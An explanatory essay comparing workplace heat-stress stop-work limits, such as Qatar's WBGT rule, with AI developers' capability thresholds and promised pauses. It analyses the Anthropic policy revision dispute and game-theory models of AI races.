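# Why promised AI pauses give way under competition: evidence from workplace heat limits

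## Heat limits at work and capability thresholds in AI

A workplace heat limit is a rule that requires work to stop or workers to rest once heat passes a stated level. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A company that adopts one promises to hold back any model that reaches that level until certain safeguards are in place. Governments write most heat limits, and some are decades old. India's cap on the wet-bulb temperature of factory workrooms dates from around 1950, according to *Heat at work*, a review for the International Labour Organization (Flouris, Graczyk and colleagues, 2024). AI companies began writing their own capability thresholds in 2023.

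Workplace heat limits and AI capability thresholds are both promises, made in advance, to stop when stopping will be expensive. A building contractor who pauses work in the heat still has to finish the job for the client, and a competitor nearby may keep working. An AI company that delays a model falls behind competitors that have not delayed theirs. Heat limits have been tested in this way far more often than AI promises, so their record can help explain when such promises are kept and when they give way.

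### How the heat index works

Muscles produce heat, and a working body has to shed it to keep its core near 37 °C. Flouris and colleagues explain that physical and mental performance suffers when core temperature rises above 38 °C, and that the risk of organ damage and death climbs sharply above 40.6 °C. Sweat cools the skin only as it evaporates, which happens more slowly in humid air and faster in wind. Direct sun adds heat that a shaded thermometer doesn't register. Air temperature alone is therefore a poor guide to danger. Of the 15 national frameworks in the review that use an indicator of heat stress, ten use the wet-bulb globe temperature (WBGT), an index in degrees that combines humidity, radiant heat, air movement and air temperature.

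Three instruments supply the index, which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, OSHA (2017), sets out in its technical manual. The natural wet-bulb thermometer has a wetted bulb open to the moving air. Evaporation cools it much as sweat cools skin, so it reads well below the air temperature on a dry, windy day and close to it on a still, humid one. The globe thermometer sits inside a hollow copper sphere, painted matt black, that soaks up radiant heat from the sun or from hot machinery. The dry-bulb thermometer gives the ordinary air temperature. Outdoors, the three readings combine as a weighted average:

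WBGT = 0.7 × natural wet-bulb + 0.2 × globe + 0.1 × air temperature

Suppose that the instruments on a building site read 28 °C, 45 °C and 36 °C:

0.7 × 28 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.1 × 36 = 19.6 + 9.0 + 3.6 = 32.2 °C

The result is lower than the air temperature, which can mislead anyone who reads it as one. The index depends mostly on the wet-bulb temperature, and a one-degree change in that moves it seven times as far as a one-degree change in air temperature. A drier site with air at 44 °C, a globe at 53 °C and a wet bulb at 24 °C would have an index of 31.8 °C, lower than the first site's, although its air is eight degrees hotter. Indoors, away from the sun, the formula omits the air temperature and gives the globe temperature a weight of 30 per cent. For continuous exposure, OSHA averages the index over an hour, so a brief gust or a passing cloud counts only for the minutes it lasts.

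### Qatar's rule

Qatar's *Decision of the Minister of Administrative Development, Labour and Social Affairs* No. 17 of 2021 requires employers to monitor and record workplace conditions and to stop work wherever the heat-stress index exceeds 32.1 °C. The duty applies all year and at any hour. Critics dispute whether the limit is low enough.

Decision 17 also contains a separate ban that does not depend on an instrument reading. From 1 June to 15 September, nobody may work in the sun, or in outdoor places without shade and ventilation, between 10:00 and 15:30. This replaced a shorter ban from 2007, which according to Doha News ran from 11:30 to 15:00 between 15 June and 31 August.

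The rule also requires employers to assess heat risks with their workers, train them by the beginning of May each year, and provide cool water, shaded rest areas and free annual health checks. Where several employers share a site, the main contractor must follow up on the others. Workers who have good reason to think that heat threatens their health may stop work and complain to the ministry, and the employer may not dismiss them for it. The minister may close all or part of a workplace for a violation. Companies working on oil and gas projects are exempt from all of this. The rule was still in force in the summer of 2026, when the labour ministry repeated the midday hours and the 32.1 °C limit at the start of its yearly campaign, according to The Peninsula's *Work must be suspended at sites where WBGT index exceeds 32.1°C* (2026).

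### Workload, clothing and acclimatisation

A single WBGT limit for every worker is simple to enforce, but it does not account for differences in how much heat workers' bodies produce. WBGT describes the surroundings, while much of the heat a worker has to lose comes from the work itself. An office worker at rest produces roughly 100 to 125 watts, while someone digging with pick and shovel produces more than 465, according to Flouris and colleagues. At the same WBGT, the digger's core temperature will rise while the office worker's may hold steady. Many limits therefore fall as effort rises. The international standard ISO 7243 sets reference values of 30 °C for light work, 28 °C for moderate, 26 °C for heavy and 25 °C for very heavy. Cyprus's limits are higher but also fall with effort, and acclimatised workers must stop above 32.2 °C for light work, 31.1 °C for moderate and 30 °C for heavy.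 Qatar's single limit is close to the Cypriot limit for light work.

Clothing matters because it can slow the evaporation of sweat. The limits recommended by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health assume a single layer, a long-sleeved shirt and trousers (Jacklitsch, Williams and colleagues, 2016, *Occupational Exposure to Heat and Hot Environments*). Thicker or less permeable clothing calls for a lower limit. A fully impermeable suit prevents the wearer from losing heat by evaporation to the outside air, so the institute prefers plain air temperature to WBGT as the measure.

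Acclimatisation is the body's adjustment to repeated work in heat. OSHA advises employers to build up a new worker's exposure over 7 to 14 days, and to allow two or three days for readjustment after a week or more away. Acclimatisation raises the safe limit substantially. For a 70 kg worker doing moderate work for the full hour, Jacklitsch and colleagues give a limit of 27.8 °C if the worker is acclimatised and 25 °C if not. The building site, at 32.2 °C, is more than four degrees above the acclimatised limit.

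These factors can matter more than the weather, as in a death that OSHA uses as a teaching case. In June 2002, a 30-year-old mowing assistant in Toledo, Ohio, collapsed after a day's work and died of heat stroke. The air temperature was about 25 °C, too low for a rule based only on air temperature to have stopped work. The man was wearing two pairs of work trousers and taking medication that carried a warning about extreme heat. His internal temperature at the hospital was 42 °C.

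### Stopping, resting and the midday ban

Heat rules also differ in what they require when it is hot, and some require work to stop. Besides Qatar and Cyprus, Flouris and colleagues list Thailand, where work must stop above 34 °C WBGT for light work, 32 °C for moderate work and 30 °C for very heavy work, and Greece, whose limits range from 32.5 °C down to 30 °C. China uses air temperature instead and requires outdoor work to stop for the day at 40 °C.

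Singapore requires rest breaks but lets work continue. Above 32 °C WBGT, people doing heavy labour should get at least ten minutes' rest in the shade every hour, and from 33 °C at least fifteen. The term "stop-work rule" covers both rules that halt work and rules that require rest, because both impose a duty triggered by a measured limit.

A ban set by clock and calendar doesn't require anyone to measure the heat. At the time of the 2024 review, Bahrain banned outdoor work from 12:00 to 16:00 in July and August, and Kuwait from 11:00 to 16:00 from June to August. Oman's ban ran from 12:30 to 15:30, also from June to August, and that of the United Arab Emirates from 12:30 to 15:00 between 15 June and 15 September. An inspector with a watch can see whether anyone is breaking such a rule. But the rule ignores the actual heat, so it stops work at noon on a mild June day and permits it on a humid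 evening when conditions would exceed any WBGT limit in the region.

At the 32.2 °C site, everyone would stop work in Qatar. In Cyprus the bricklayers would stop, but a colleague on light duties could continue because the reading is at the limit for light work, not above it. In Singapore the bricklayers would work fifty minutes of each hour. In Oman, whether they stop would depend on whether it is past 12:30 p.m. Some countries combine these designs. Qatar has both a ban and a limit. Saudi Arabia has a midday ban, breaks that take up a quarter, half or three quarters of working time as a heat index rises, and a suspension of work at the top of the scale.

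### If-then commitments in AI

A large AI model gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, so developers have to test it to find out what it can do. Some of its abilities may be dangerous. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place or halt training or deployment until it does. The "if" part is the capability threshold, and the halt is a pause. A company's safety framework is the document it publishes to set out its thresholds, safeguards and decision procedures.

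Biological weapons are the standard example, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for them. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the same person could have done using the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found does not count. OpenAI promises not to release a model at this level until safeguards against misuse are in place, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and limiting access to trusted users. It also promises tighter security against theft of the model.

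A model reaches the higher "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it carries out the whole process of making a biological threat, through connected laboratory equipment, without human intervention. OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards would be sufficient for such a model, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has. This is the clearest AI counterpart to a stop-work rule, because the halt applies whether or not the company plans to release the model.

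OpenAI first runs automated tests that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, and include topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The group may find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. It then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

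METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first one that September, called it the Responsible Scaling Policy, and changed its terms in February 2026. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, now in a second version. Google DeepMind adopted a Frontier Safety Framework based on what it calls Critical Capability Levels. In the current edition, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the biological level when it gives people with low to medium resources help that adds to expected harm at a severe scale. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve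 documents contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

### The five parts of a stop rule

Workplace heat limits and AI capability thresholds are very different rules, but each needs a trigger, a measurement, someone who decides, a required response and a condition for resuming.

| Part | Qatar's heat limit | OpenAI's biological thresholds |
|---|---|---|
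| Trigger | WBGT beyond 32.1 °C | Meaningful help to novices with a known threat (High); a novel threat, or production without human intervention (Critical) |
| Measurement | Approved WBGT devices at the workplace, or the figure the ministry announces | Automated tests, with deeper expert studies if the advisory group wants them |
| Who decides | The employer; workers may stop on their own account, and the minister may close the site | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board may reverse the decision |
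| Required response | Stop work | Safeguards before release (High); halt development (Critical) |
| Condition for resuming | None stated | Safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently (High); safeguards specified to a Critical standard (Critical) |

The triggers in the table differ in how much interpretation they need. A meter reading is enough to tell whether conditions are beyond 32.1 °C, but deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help takes judgment, so OpenAI treats test scores as indications to be weighed with other evidence. It also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of the same model. To address this, Google sets alert thresholds meant to warn when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

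The two columns are more alike on who decides. In Qatar, the employer who reads the meter also pays for the idle crew, and the executive who rules on an OpenAI model runs the company that wants to sell it. The columns differ on who else may act. Decision 17 lets workers stop work and lets a minister close the workplace, whereas everyone with a say under OpenAI's framework is inside the company or on its board.

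Drafters most easily leave out the condition for resuming. Qatar's midday ban ends at 15:30, but the decision sets no reading at which work may restart after a stop for 32.1 °C. An employer could treat 32.0 °C as permission to restart, or wait until evening. The American recommendations are more exact. Jacklitsch and colleagues recommend measuring at least every hour at the hottest times, changing the work after two consecutive readings above the limit, and keeping those changes until two consecutive readings are back within it.

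A contractor who stops work because of heat only has to wait for the temperature to fall, and can usually resume the same day. Waiting does not make an AI model less capable, so a company that pauses because its model has crossed a capability threshold can resume only after it has built safeguards and judged them sufficient. Nobody can say on the first day how long that will take.

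## What counts as overriding a threshold

A contractor who doesn't want to stop for heat can ignore the limit or find a quieter way to keep working. The crew can stop late, the foreman can take the reading somewhere cooler, or the manager can rewrite the limit. AI companies have much the same choices, and disputes over whether a company kept its word are often about which of these it did.

### Four outcomes

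Suppose a building company in a country with no legal heat limit has written its own rule that work stops whenever the WBGT exceeds 32 °C. One afternoon in June the meter reads 32.2 °C.

A threshold holds if conditions reach it and the promised response follows, which here means that the crew stops work. The company bends the threshold if it leaves the text unchanged but responds late or only in part, or if it carries on when it is unclear whether the limit has been crossed. For example, a crew bends the limit if it finishes pouring concrete before resting. A foreman bends it if he has two meters with readings on either side of the limit, 31.9 °C and 32.2 °C, and goes by the lower one. The company breaches the threshold if the text plainly requires a response and none comes. It redefines the threshold if it changes the text so that it no longer has to respond, for instance by raising the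 limit to 33 °C.

A limit that no reading has ever reached fits none of these descriptions. A site in a cool climate may never have overridden its limit, but that is no evidence of what its managers would do in a heatwave.

The word "plainly" separates a breach from a bend. Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes more judgment than reading a meter, so an AI company that carries on in a doubtful case will usually have bent its threshold at most. A company can also treat the threshold as crossed when in doubt. Anthropic brought in its third level of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

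A single promise can have more than one outcome, as when a company bends a rule and then redefines it. Anthropic's first policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. The company's public change log, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes an admission from October 2024 that the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

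### Telling an override from a justified revision

Overriding a threshold means bending, breaching or redefining it to avoid the cost of stopping, so a crew that stops late because the meter's battery died has not overridden anything. A manager who rewrites a limit has not necessarily overridden it either, because a limit set for other clothing or for new workers can be wrong for the crew at hand. A revision is justified when the reasons for it would still hold if stopping cost nothing.

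Outsiders cannot see motives, so they have to go by signs, such as when the change was made. A manager who sets a limit with the week's forecast on the desk knows which working days will be lost, which a manager setting it in winter cannot know. The direction of the change matters too, since tightening a rule adds to its author's costs and needs little defence. Loosening a rule should rest on new evidence about the danger, not about the expense. Someone who doesn't pay for the stop should approve the change, and the people who rely on the rule should hear of it before it takes effect.

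METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the original proposal for AI, already asked developers to ensure that changes don't happen "in a rushed or opaque way". In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised that its board would approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors, and that the document would show each update before it took effect. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the roles of the board and the Trust but allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date. The public may therefore learn of a change on the day it takes effect, too late to object. Board approval is also only a partial safeguard, because directors are responsible for the company's revenue as well as its promises.

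### Three cases on one building site

The following cases are invented, and all three happen at the company with the 32 °C limit.

On the June afternoon, the foreman has measured an index of 32.2 °C in the sun, from a wet bulb at 28 °C, a globe at 45 °C and air at 36 °C. He then carries the instruments under an awning while the crew keeps working in the sun. In the shade, the globe falls to 37 °C and the other two readings stay the same, so the index drops to 19.6 + 7.4 + 3.6 = 30.6 °C.

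In another year, the company's doctor measures the crew's core temperatures over the summer. She finds that acclimatised workers on light tasks stayed below 38 °C at heat readings of up to 32.5 °C. In January the manager proposes raising the limit to 32.5 °C for those workers only.

In a third year, the forecast for one week in June is 33 °C every afternoon, and the company will owe the client a penalty if a floor isn't finished by Friday. On Monday the manager raises the limit to 33 °C for everybody.

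| Test | Foreman moves the meter | Manager acts on a study | Manager acts on a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the threshold already near? | Yes, already passed | No, it was winter | Yes, forecast for that week |
| Looser or tighter? | Looser in effect; the text is the same | Looser, for light tasks | Looser, for everyone |
| New evidence about the danger? | None | The doctor's measurements | None |
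| Who approved it? | Nobody | The doctor and a committee of workers | The manager alone |
| Who heard of it? | Nobody | The whole site, two months ahead | The foremen, that morning |

The foreman breached the threshold because he knew the reading in the sun, and the text plainly required a stop at that reading. If he had started measuring under the awning at dawn, before anyone had a reading from the sun, he would only have bent the threshold. Measuring in the shade is harder to catch than rewriting the limit because there are no old and new texts to compare. The tests therefore have to cover changes in how a company measures and in what it has written.

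Both managers loosened the threshold by redefining it, but only the one with the deadline overrode it. Other cases could be harder to judge. Suppose the manager with the deadline finds the doctor's study and cites it. The evidence is real, but it covers only light tasks up to 32.5 °C, and he is using it to justify heavy work at 33 °C. Or suppose the study is sound, covers the whole crew, and happens to arrive on the Monday of the deadline week. The timing would look suspicious even though he had good reasons for the change.

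One solution is to stop first and revise afterwards. The crew rests while the doctor and the committee read the study, and if they agree, the new limit applies from then on. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a similar procedure. If a model reached a test threshold before the next level of safeguards was ready, the company would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, and the model was confirmed not to be close to the danger, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy by the full procedure before resuming training. A late revision made this way is much less suspicious, because the company has already stopped and accepted the delay.

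Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six is easier to defend than its timing suggests. The company loosened the rule after a lapse, but it disclosed the lapse and the change together, and its reason was that rushing makes tests worse. That reason would hold even if the company lost nothing by a delay. With less frequent tests, though, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for longer.

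### Whether a promise its author can rewrite is a commitment

These tests assume that whoever sets a limit may change it. In February 2026, a public dispute began over whether such a limit was ever a commitment, when Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. The main reason it gave was that stopping alone would let less careful companies set the pace.

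Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic introduced the 2023 policy as a framework "that will evolve over time". *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) told readers that a new version was coming, and in the February 2026 edition Anthropic wrote that it had always intended the policy to be "a living document". Karnofsky adds that nobody in 2023 could foresee which safeguards would matter most, and that a company bound to a bad guess may spend its effort on the wrong thing or follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat it as untouchable. He thinks a change should be judged on its merits, without a presumption against it.

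Karnofsky also argues that the promises could work without being ironclad, because a company that has publicly named a standard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. His evidence is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Building that defence required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. His judgment carries some weight because he is an insider, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

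The critics can also cite Anthropic's own words. In 2023 the company declared in bold type that "we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or to hold back new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment". In the first version, Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental" and mentioned a substantial loosening only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. Strictly, this was a forecast and did not limit the board's power, but it is hard to see how a reader in 2023 could have taken it as notice that the pause commitment itself might be dropped.

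In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, objects in the same piece that commitments exist for the times when keeping them is hard. He adds that Anthropic used these commitments to recruit worried researchers and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself in this way.

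Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "commit". Before the policy changed, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that its conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the change, he maintained that he had been describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Someone on the forum compared this to a website that cites its privacy policy when users worry about their messages, then changes the policy and sends the messages to strangers. In Hubinger's sense, a commitment is a rule the company follows until it publishes another. Such a promise has some value because it rules out secret exceptions. But a bricklayer who took the job because of the 32 °C limit expected the limit to still apply the next summer.

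Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, replies that no version of the policy defined what a commitment was or what would follow from breaking one. He thinks Anthropic does abide by whatever policy it has published. But he also says that the company and many of its staff, himself included, deserve criticism for making the early promises sound much firmer than they were. The philosopher Robert Long thinks the disagreement with Hubinger is largely about words, but that an employee who called the policy a commitment should have fought the change or should now own up to the decision to break it. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but still wants the company held to account for promising it.

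Karnofsky's case contains a tension. If embarrassment gives a promise its force, a company that can rewrite the promise without embarrassment has little to fear from missing it. Mowshowitz makes this point when he describes public anger at broken commitments as the enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky answers that revision was never easy. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year, and he would like future changes to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI take a position between the two in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). They fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pause was binding, but prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not have kept.

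A promise can be binding even if it can be revised, since every law can be repealed. Qatar's 2007 midday work ban bound contractors until Qatar replaced it in 2021, and the contractors could not repeal it themselves. A company's safety framework is weaker because the company that has to stop can also change the rule, with approval from its own board.

The February 2026 change has a mixed record on the five tests. Thomas dates early discussion of something like it to January 2025, but two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic had reported that ruling out one threshold, for automating AI research, was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new text was looser on pausing and stricter on reporting risks. Anthropic's board approved it, and the company published it with a long explanation on the day it took effect. The change does worst on the evidence. Some of Karnofsky's reasons would hold even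 if stopping had no downside, such as his worry that the old rules drew effort away from routine security, and he sees the revision mainly as a fix for design flaws. The company's main reason, the danger of falling behind, would not hold. Judged by that reason, the change was an override, although Anthropic made it openly and before any pause was due. Anthropic would object that the downside it had in mind was for safety, since responsible developers who fell behind could no longer do safety research.

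## Why competition makes a promised pause costly to keep

A company can sincerely promise to pause and still have good reason to carry on when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency, where a plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when they have to act on it. The problem can arise without rivals, but competition makes it worse because a developer that pauses alone loses time and also gives its rivals a lead.

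### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will not build dams or levees for anyone who does. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

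In both cases the government announces a policy to influence what people do beforehand. Once they have acted, keeping its word has only downsides for the government. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at each date, given what people have already done and that the government will choose in the same way later. Such a policy can leave society worse off than a fixed rule would. This can happen even if the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly, because nothing makes next year's policymaker consider how expectations of next year's policy affect what people do now.

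The building company with its own 32 °C limit has the same problem. In January the limit helps it recruit bricklayers without delaying any work. By June the bricklayers have signed on, and stopping work because of the heat delays the job. A promised AI pause can likewise attract staff, reassure governments and encourage rivals to make similar promises, and the AI company gets most of these benefits before any model crosses the threshold.

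Breaking the promise will make it harder for the builder to recruit next January, which may be enough to make the manager stop work. The loss of trust is less likely to deter an AI company that expects the next model to settle who leads the industry, because trust would matter less once it had won.

### Binding oneself in advance

One remedy is to change the choice one will face later. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would pay more, so a refusal isn't convincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $19,000, the house would now cost him $24,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

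Schelling points out that the seller can undo the bet by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer. A commitment therefore lasts only as long as the people who can cancel it choose to keep it. A company's own directors can cancel its safety framework without anyone paying them to do so.

Vague limits make a promised pause weaker. If a limit leaves room for judgment, as capability thresholds do, everyone can foresee that those who must act on it will prefer to decide that nobody has reached it. Schelling made this argument about threats, but it applies to pauses too. He also expects a negotiator who has to retreat to look for a "rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment".

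Being bound can be an advantage. Few people would lend to a corporation or sign a contract with it if they couldn't sue it. Similarly, a developer would find it easier to persuade a rival to pause if others could sue the developer for breaking its own pause.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that has reached a capability threshold. Each must pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's payoff first.

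| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is better by 1 in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

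A gains by continuing even if it believes B's promise to pause, so B's sincerity does not solve the problem. Schelling concludes that in a game with this structure, both players must be able to make enforceable promises if they move at the same time. If they move in turn, only the second player needs to be bound, because the first can then safely pause.

Now suppose that a developer that continues alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a company that broke a pause its rival kept. If B pauses, A now does better by pausing, with 3 against 2. If B continues, A still does better by continuing, with 1 against 0. A's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. If that probability is p, the expected payoffs are:

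Pausing: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Continuing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1

Pausing is at least as good for A as continuing when 3p ≥ p + 1, which means p is at least one half. If p is 70 per cent, pausing gives A 2.1 and continuing gives 1.7. If p is 40 per cent, pausing gives 1.2 and continuing gives 1.4, so A continues even though it would prefer a joint pause.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers pause and one where both continue, and which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. An inspector who can show A that B has stopped training may be enough to secure a pause, since neither developer wants to break a pause it knows the other is keeping. In the first game, the same inspector would only show A that it can now get 4 by continuing.

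Fear of a shared disaster can turn the first game into an assurance game. Suppose the original payoffs still apply, but each developer faces an expected loss of 2 from a catastrophe if at least one of them continues. Continuing alone then gives 2, pausing alone gives −2, and both get −1 if both continue. Pausing makes A better off by 1 if B pauses and worse off by 1 if B continues. These are the same differences as in the second game, so the probability of B pausing that A needs in order to pause is again one half.

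However, the danger does not affect the choice of a developer that is certain its rival will continue, because it faces the loss of 2 whatever it does, so the loss cancels out when it compares its options. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model of the AI race on a similar cancellation and concludes that fear of being beaten will dominate both sides' decisions. In the small game, that conclusion holds only if each side already expects the other to race.

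### Penalties and the chance of detection

In the first game, developers need a penalty for continuing to make pausing the better choice. If a developer that continues expects to lose F, continuing gives it 4 − F when its rival pauses and 1 − F when its rival continues, while pausing gives it 3 and 0. Pausing is therefore better in both cases once F is above 1. The 1 represents what a developer gains by continuing instead of pausing, so if that gain is worth a billion dollars, the expected penalty must exceed a billion dollars.

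An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. To deter violations in the first game, the penalty has to exceed 4 if inspectors catch one violation in four, and 20 if they catch one in twenty.

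For an offender who is indifferent to risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the fine matters. A government could then save money by employing few inspectors and imposing enormous fines. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very harsh. He also reports that judges commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters more than a heavier sentence does. In his model, that is true of offenders who like risk. Companies also can't pay more than they have, so a fine of 20 deters a company with only 5 to lose no more than a fine of 5 does.

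A penalty too small to change the outcome of the first game can help in the second. An expected penalty of 0.5 lowers A's payoff from continuing to p + 0.5, so A pauses if it thinks the probability that B will pause is at least one quarter. But the penalty should apply to both developers. If only A faces a large penalty in the first game, A pauses and gets 0, while B continues and gets 4. A would then have good reason to oppose the law or move outside its jurisdiction.

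Rivals can also punish each other if the game is repeated. Suppose that each developer pauses as long as the other has always paused, but develops in every round after a breach. A developer that breaks the pause gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping the pause is worthwhile if the developer values each round at least a third as much as the one before. If a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, the developer that broke the pause gets 4 twice, and the required fraction rises from 0.33 to about 0.58.

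Schelling suggests dividing a large promise into small ones to limit what each side risks by going first. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both hesitate to give first. If they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Developers could similarly agree to a series of short pauses, each starting only after proof that the other side kept the previous one. This works less well near the end of a race, when few rounds remain to punish cheating.

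### Models of an AI race

Besides pausing or continuing, real developers can take fewer precautions, and they know something about how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that includes both. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

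A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between teams. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety has two effects. It raises the team's chance of winning, by an amount that is larger when μ is small, and it adds danger if the team does win. With n teams, the two balance at:

safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

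With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, both take every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

More information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the formulas give a disaster risk of two thirds whether the teams know their own capabilities or each other's. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

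Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion about openness because their firms can respond to each other over time. Two firms each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between those two. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's grows. The firms can race or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

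The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value to a firm as it actually has. In one of their examples, safety research moves at half of full speed, and a firm's own progress affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's does. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain restraint, and each earns more when both race than when both pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the assurance game. Above 1, pacing remains stable but unconditional racing does not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

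Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If firms see each other's progress only when a product comes out, a firm can race before then and build a lead that its rival can't undo. At intermediate levels of danger, firms may keep pacing themselves only if the delay in seeing each other's progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so they can use information to calculate how much safety to give up but not to punish a rival. Whether openness helps a pause therefore depends on whether rivals can still react to what they learn.

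Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company can achieve by slowing down alone. The paper models three equally careful labs competing for a commercial prize while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. When all three race, they put half of their computing power into making models more capable, the advance takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, the advance takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they put into capabilities from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three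 would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

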